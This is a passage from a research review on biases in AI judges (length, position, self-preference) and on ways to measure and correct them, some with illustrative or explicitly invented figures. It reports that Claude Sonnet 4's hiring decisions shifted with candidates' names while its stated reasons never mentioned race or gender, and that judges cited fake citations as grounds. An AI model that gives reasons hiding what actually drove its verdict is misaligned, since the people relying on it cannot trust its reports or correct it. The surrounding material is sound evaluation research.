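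Training the models on correct reports for half the characters made their reports more accurate. Their reports for the other half then correlated with their actual weights at about 0.75. For new characters, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

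These are impressive figures for models from 2024, but a good correlation isn't enough for a judge to correct itself. If reported and actual weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the report had the right sign only about two times in three. Correlation also ignores scale. A model that reported every weight at twice its true size would have the same correlation as one that reported the true sizes, but if it corrected itself by the amounts it reported, it would turn every bias into an equal bias in the opposite direction.

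Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the preferences as well as act on them. A model may also report a preference for high ceilings more readily than one its training has taught it to call unfair.

Lindsey tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. While a model was working, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In his example, Opus 4.1 reported the intrusion before its own writing could have revealed it, so it must have relied on something internal. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and other models in the study did worse. Newer models may do better, but a small,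 constant preference for long answers is probably harder to detect than a pattern a researcher suddenly adds.

Judges' explanations of their verdicts reveal some biases but not others. Ye and colleagues found that judges gave citations as a reason for preferring an answer, even when the citations were fake. Their preferences about answers they knew had been revised did not show in the same way. In the *BIASSCOPE* study, Lai and colleagues found more biases when they asked a judge to explain its mistaken reasoning further after its first explanation. The number rose from 43 to 48 in one model and from 25 to 27 in another.

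*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. It attaches irrelevant labels to answers, such as the author's age, ethnicity or education, or a date of 1950 or 2025. A faithful judge should either keep its verdict or cite the label as a reason for changing it. Claude Sonnet 4 failed a similar test in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, where its decisions changed with the candidate's name but its stated reasons never included race or gender.

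Asking a second model to check the first one's account is not a safe solution. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. The judges' ratings of wordiness also followed the length of the text much more closely than people's did (a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.44). A stated bias therefore needs checking against the judge's own verdicts rather than another judge's opinion.

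### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have compared a judge's stated bias, its measured bias and its response to a warning in one experiment, though doing so would be fairly simple.

The researcher would first ask the judge to predict how often, in 100 hypothetical pairs of answers with the same content but one answer in each pair padded, it would choose the longer answer, choose the shorter one or call a tie. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by 100 gives a stated bias on the same scale as signed bias. The researcher should ask in a separate conversation, so that the question does not act as a warning, and in several wordings, since a single reply may be erratic. Next, the judge would evaluate real pairs of this kind without a warning, which gives its measured bias. It would then evaluate them again with a warning that mentions length but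 not which way judges usually lean.

Suppose Judge A has a measured bias of +0.40 but states only +0.10, while Judge B has a measured bias of −0.10 but states +0.30. The table shows the bias that would remain after the warning. The illustrative assumptions are that a push shifts the bias by 0.25 and that caution turns half of all wins, for either answer, into ties.

| What determines the shift | Judge A (measured +0.40, stated +0.10) | Judge B (measured −0.10, stated +0.30) |
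|---|---|---|
| Stated bias | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Measured bias | 0 | 0 |
| A push against length | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Caution | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Nothing, because the lean comes from training | +0.40 | −0.10 |

If the shift follows the stated bias, Judge A undercorrects and Judge B makes its existing bias four times as large. The flexible correction model would predict the same result for people with the same mistaken beliefs. If the shift follows the measured bias, the warning works as developers hope, and the judge has some usable information about its own bias even though it cannot report that bias accurately.

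Some of these predictions are too close to tell apart with two judges and one warning. With few ties, distinguishing −0.35 from −0.40 in Judge B would take about 2,700 pairs, while distinguishing +0.15 from +0.30 in Judge A would take a little over 300. Adding a second, more forceful warning would be more efficient. If it doubled the push to 0.50, Judge A would end at −0.10 and Judge B at −0.60, but a shift that followed the stated bias would stay the same. The researcher would need to ask for the stated bias again with each warning in the prompt, in case the stronger wording also changed that estimate.

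Repeating the test without a tie option would show whether cautious tie verdicts were hiding an overcorrection. Replacing the warning with an unrelated sentence of similar length would show how much of the shift comes from any change to the prompt, which was a problem with GPT-4's order results.

A larger version could assign the biases at random. Using Plunkett and colleagues' method, a researcher could train copies of one judge on verdicts that favour long or short answers to different degrees. The copies would share almost everything they had learned about judges in general but differ in their own bias. If a warning moved them all by the same amount in the same direction, they would be relying on a learned description or reacting against the cue. If copies that favoured short answers moved towards long ones, they would be responding to their own bias.

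The researcher could also assign the beliefs, which the early studies of people did not do, by telling some copies of the model that earlier tests had found them biased towards long answers and telling others the reverse. The same judge can evaluate the same pairs under each condition, with no memory of the previous one. A false test result might itself act as an instruction to adjust the judgments, so the researcher should vary the prompt's tone separately from the figure it reports. If the judgments shifted with the figure and not the tone, that would be good evidence that the judge was correcting for the reported bias.

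## Ways to correct a judge without relying on its own estimate

To correct its own bias, a judge needs an accurate estimate of how large the bias is. Developers can avoid relying on the judge's estimate by removing the surface cue from its input, or by measuring the bias against an outside standard and subtracting it. In the earlier formula, removing the cue sets the cue difference *x* to zero, so the size of *b* no longer matters. Measuring the bias produces an estimate from data, which can also be wrong, but a researcher can check it.

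### Judging both orders

Position bias is the simplest to correct, because the judge can compare each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose answer A is better by *q* and the judge favors the first slot by *b*. Its preference for A is *q* + *b* when A comes first and *q* − *b* when A comes second. The average is *q*, whatever the size or direction of the bias.

Many developers use a stricter rule that accepts a winner only if it wins in both orders and otherwise records a tie. With a bias of 0.20, an answer that is better by 0.30 still wins, but one that is better by 0.10 gets a tie. Either approach doubles the number of judge calls, and neither affects a preference for length, since a long answer is long in either position.

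Soumik tested the stricter rule on five judges, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The rule raised every judge's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and lowered it on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges had called only 3% or 4% ties, so some of the ties the rule added were correct. On LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, so every tie is a mistake.

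### Which remedies raised agreement with people

Soumik compared this rule with a rubric of five criteria, an instruction to reason step by step, and a combined method that uses the rubric and the reasoning in both orders. The table shows the percentage of MT-Bench verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
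| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

With 20 comparisons, chance alone should produce about one result that looks significant. After a correction for this, three gains remained significant in Soumik's main analysis, a regression: the combined method with Claude and with Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning with Claude. In a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combined method remained significant. The experiment could easily miss a gain of less than 4 or 5 points, so it does not show that the remedies are useless for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

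The best result cost only about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini Flash. But on LLMBar, the combined method cut Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

Higher agreement did not always mean less bias. The combined method moved Claude's signed length bias from −0.12 to +0.14, GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28 and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. With only 50 pairs, chance could explain Claude's reversal, but GPT-4o's margin shifted by 16 verdicts. The rubric rewards completeness, which may favor longer answers. However, step-by-step reasoning without the rubric moved GPT-4o's bias almost as far, to +0.26.

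### Hiding or rewriting the cue

Some cues are easy to hide from the judge. A developer can remove formatting by converting both answers to plain text before the judge sees them, which Soumik recommends but did not test. The two-step remedy described earlier hides citations by reducing each answer to a record of its content. Authorship is harder to hide because a model may recognise its own wording.

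Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce judges' preference for their own answers by disguising who wrote them. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged their own answers against those of the other models. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges that recognised their own answer were much more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63).

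Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognized their own answers less often, and they picked the right answer more often in these cases. Worse wording could have had the same effect, so the researchers also showed the altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and those judges changed their preferences much less. People who compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals rated them equally good.

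However, recognition and undeserved self-preference rose when the judge paraphrased its rival's whole answer, so that both answers were in its own style. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles matched, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with. If so, no rewording can remove the bias completely, because a judge that answered the question wrongly repeats its mistake when it judges. A full paraphrase is also more likely than a two-word swap to change an answer's quality.

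### Adjusting for length

Benchmark developers often adjust a judge's results instead of changing the judge. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the method as fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and then setting the length difference to zero. The regression has separate terms for the models' abilities, the effect of length and the difficulty of the instruction, according to *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

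Suppose a model's ability adds 0.2 to its log odds of winning and its longer answers add 0.6. Its raw win rate is about 69%, but its length-controlled win rate, which leaves out the effect of length, is 55%. The adjustment takes almost no extra work because it needs no new verdicts. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a similar adjustment lowered one model's score on a benchmark's hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3 without changing the answers or verdicts.

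However, Xu and colleagues proved that the verdicts alone cannot show how much of the length effect is bias. Human ratings can supply the missing information, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates with simulated ratings of short requests by language learners. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the judge's, so part of the judge's preference for length was justified. To isolate the rest, the tutorial subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each request and measures how this gap grows with length. It grew by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, and only that excess needs correcting.

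*Play Favorites* (2025) also compared judges with human ratings. Its judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human scores. Subtracting the whole length effect would therefore have penalized longer answers that humans also rated higher. The paper also found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama models underrated theirs on faithfulness to the source. Lowering every judge's scores for its own answers would have made the Llama judges more biased on that measure.

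Researchers have also tried outside measurement on other biases. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asks a judge for random numbers to find out which ones it favours regardless of content, then corrects its scores for that preference. This usually helped when judges scored summaries or the similarity of sentences, but did little on a task about aligning language models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much irrelevant changes affect a judge and adds enough random noise to limit their influence. The noise doesn't tilt the result toward either answer, but it makes small differences in quality harder to detect.

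### Calibrating groups of cases

A single adjustment for length treats all pairs alike, although a judge may favour length more in some kinds of pair than in others. CaLLM, a method from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects different groups of pairs separately. The judge first gives its confidence that people would prefer the first answer. CaLLM compares these figures with real human choices, looks for groups where the judge's confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts it there. Suppose the judge is 80% confident on average when the first answer is longer, but people choose that answer only 65% of the time. CaLLM would lower the judge's confidence by about 15 points in such pairs.

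CaLLM can search for the groups in a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, so the developer does not have to name them. The researchers used five collections of human-labelled pairs, always fitting CaLLM on four-fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. The table shows the error in the group where the judge's confidence was furthest from people's choices. Errors in either direction count, so an overcorrection would raise the figure.

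| Collection | Pairs | Position: raw | Position: both orders averaged | Position: CaLLM | Length: raw | Length: length adjustment | Length: CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
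| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 |

CaLLM also raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average. Part of its advantage over averaging both orders comes from using human labels. But it also outperformed simpler calibration methods that used the same labels, so the separate group corrections help too.

Telling CaLLM which pairs involve a known bias reduced the errors further. On PKU, the length error fell from 5.6 to 2.8. The human labels determine the direction and size of the correction, so the judge doesn't have to guess them as it would after a warning.

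The main drawback is having to collect those labels. CaLLM achieved little with the 709 MT-Bench pairs, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. It also treats human preferences as correct, so if people reward padding, the calibrated judge will reward it too.

### Training a separate bias detector

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a second model to check the judge's verdicts for bias. This detector takes in the question, the answers and the verdict, and reasons about whether a bias affected the judge. If it finds one, the judge receives this reasoning and decides again. To label the training verdicts, the researchers added cues to the answers and counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it.

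They compared the detector with a plain warning, using Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for position, where it shows consistency.

| Bias | No remedy | Warning | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2 | 57.6 | 94.0 |
| Majority opinion | 65.6 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Positive tone | 86.1 | 85.6 | 90.0 |
| Position | 53.4 | 55.8 | 61.4 |

The large gain on length is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the right answer was always a bare number and the wrong one a full explanation. A detector could get every item right by favouring the shorter answer. Yang and colleagues trained one version of the detector only on whether each verdict was biased, without any reasoning. It learned this shortcut, and its accuracy fell to zero on new items where the longer answer was always right. The version trained on reasoning stayed accurate on those items,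 which is much better evidence for the method than the original test.

The detector takes 6.6 seconds and costs about a quarter of a cent per comparison. Yin and colleagues found it less reliable on newer judges than a judge's review of its own verdict, but it still raised those judges' accuracy on the length items by 2 to 13 points. On the three biases it wasn't trained on, it improved all three judges' scores for fake citations but lowered five of the six scores for the other two biases, by up to 2.6 points.

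### When outside correction goes too far

Developers who correct a model from outside can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to write higher-scoring ones. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a concise right answer and with a longer version of that right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise right answers 171, and the long right answers 477. A fair reward model would score the right answer higher equally often in both comparisons.

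An older model did better when the right answer was long. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers did not compare the same model with and without the chosen data. In addition, a small language model wrote the long versions of the answers, and any mistakes it added would have lowered their scores.

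Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of length bias by editing the models' activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did in the hiring experiments. They used the same method to reduce a preference for confident answers, but varied the strength of the edit. The table shows the correlation between the confidence a model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether it had the right answer. A higher correlation is better.

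| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the correlation in one model and more than halved it in the other two. The strongest setting mostly erased useful information about confidence, which is closer to a loss of resolution than to a reversed bias. No single strength suited every model, so developers need to tune an outside correction for each one.

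### Better prompts

A developer who cannot use these methods can still improve the prompt, for example by asking how the verdict might be wrong without suggesting a direction. In the closest test of this, Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a general review, which did little to improve accuracy on the length items. When the review prompt instead defined all seven biases, accuracy on those items rose from 94.0% to 97.8%, close to the 98.6% from naming length alone. However, those definitions do suggest a direction.

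*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking a model that question after it answers. In one demonstration, ChatGPT-4o assigned words about home to "Sara" and words about careers to "John", then identified the gender stereotype when asked the question. Hills saw similar responses in more than ten runs of each example, but did not measure accuracy, test the question on judging, or show how often it would make a model change a correct answer.

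Another option is to tell the judge the measured size of its bias, as the email to French students did. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI judges. The number may be hard for a judge to use, because a signed bias of +0.20 describes many verdicts together and does not show which ones to change.

A prompt can also specify when the cue is legitimate, for example that length should count if it adds useful information. Researchers have tested this only as part of longer instructions. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, the prompt that told judges to ignore display included such an exception, but Claude and DeepSeek still called too many ties. The paper didn't test the same prompt without the exception, so we can't tell whether the exception helped.

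### Checking a warning before use

Suppose a developer uses a judge to compare replies from a customer-service chatbot and wants to add the warning "Do not favour longer replies". The developer could check it with the kind of test described earlier:

1. Pad 200 replies without adding information, pair each with its original, and ask people to confirm that the pairs deserve a tie.
2. Add a balanced test of 200 pairs with moderate differences in quality.
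3. Run the judge twice without the warning.
4. Run the same pairs with the warning, and compare the signed bias, the accuracy in each half of the balanced test and the number of ties.
5. Confirm the result on new pairs before using the warning, and repeat the check whenever the model or the rest of the prompt changes.

The figures below are invented. The alternative warning says "Length alone should not count for or against a reply, but useful extra information should".

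| Result | No warning | Original warning | Alternative warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs: longer wins / shorter wins / ties | 84 / 44 / 72 | 30 / 78 / 92 | 58 / 52 / 90 |
| Signed bias | +0.20 | −0.24 | +0.03 |
| Correct when the longer reply is better | 88 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Correct when the shorter reply is better | 78 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The original warning makes the judge overcorrect. With 200 equal pairs, the margin of error on its signed bias is about 0.10 either way, so −0.24 is unlikely to be due to chance. A test using only the last row would have shown an eight-point improvement, but with the warning the judge gets 14 fewer verdicts right when the longer reply is better.

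The alternative is more promising, with 171 correct verdicts out of 200 compared with 166 without a warning. That gain is small enough to be luck, and the true signed bias could be anywhere from about −0.07 to +0.13. Choosing the best of several wordings also favours whichever one happened to suit these pairs, so the developer needs new pairs for the final check.
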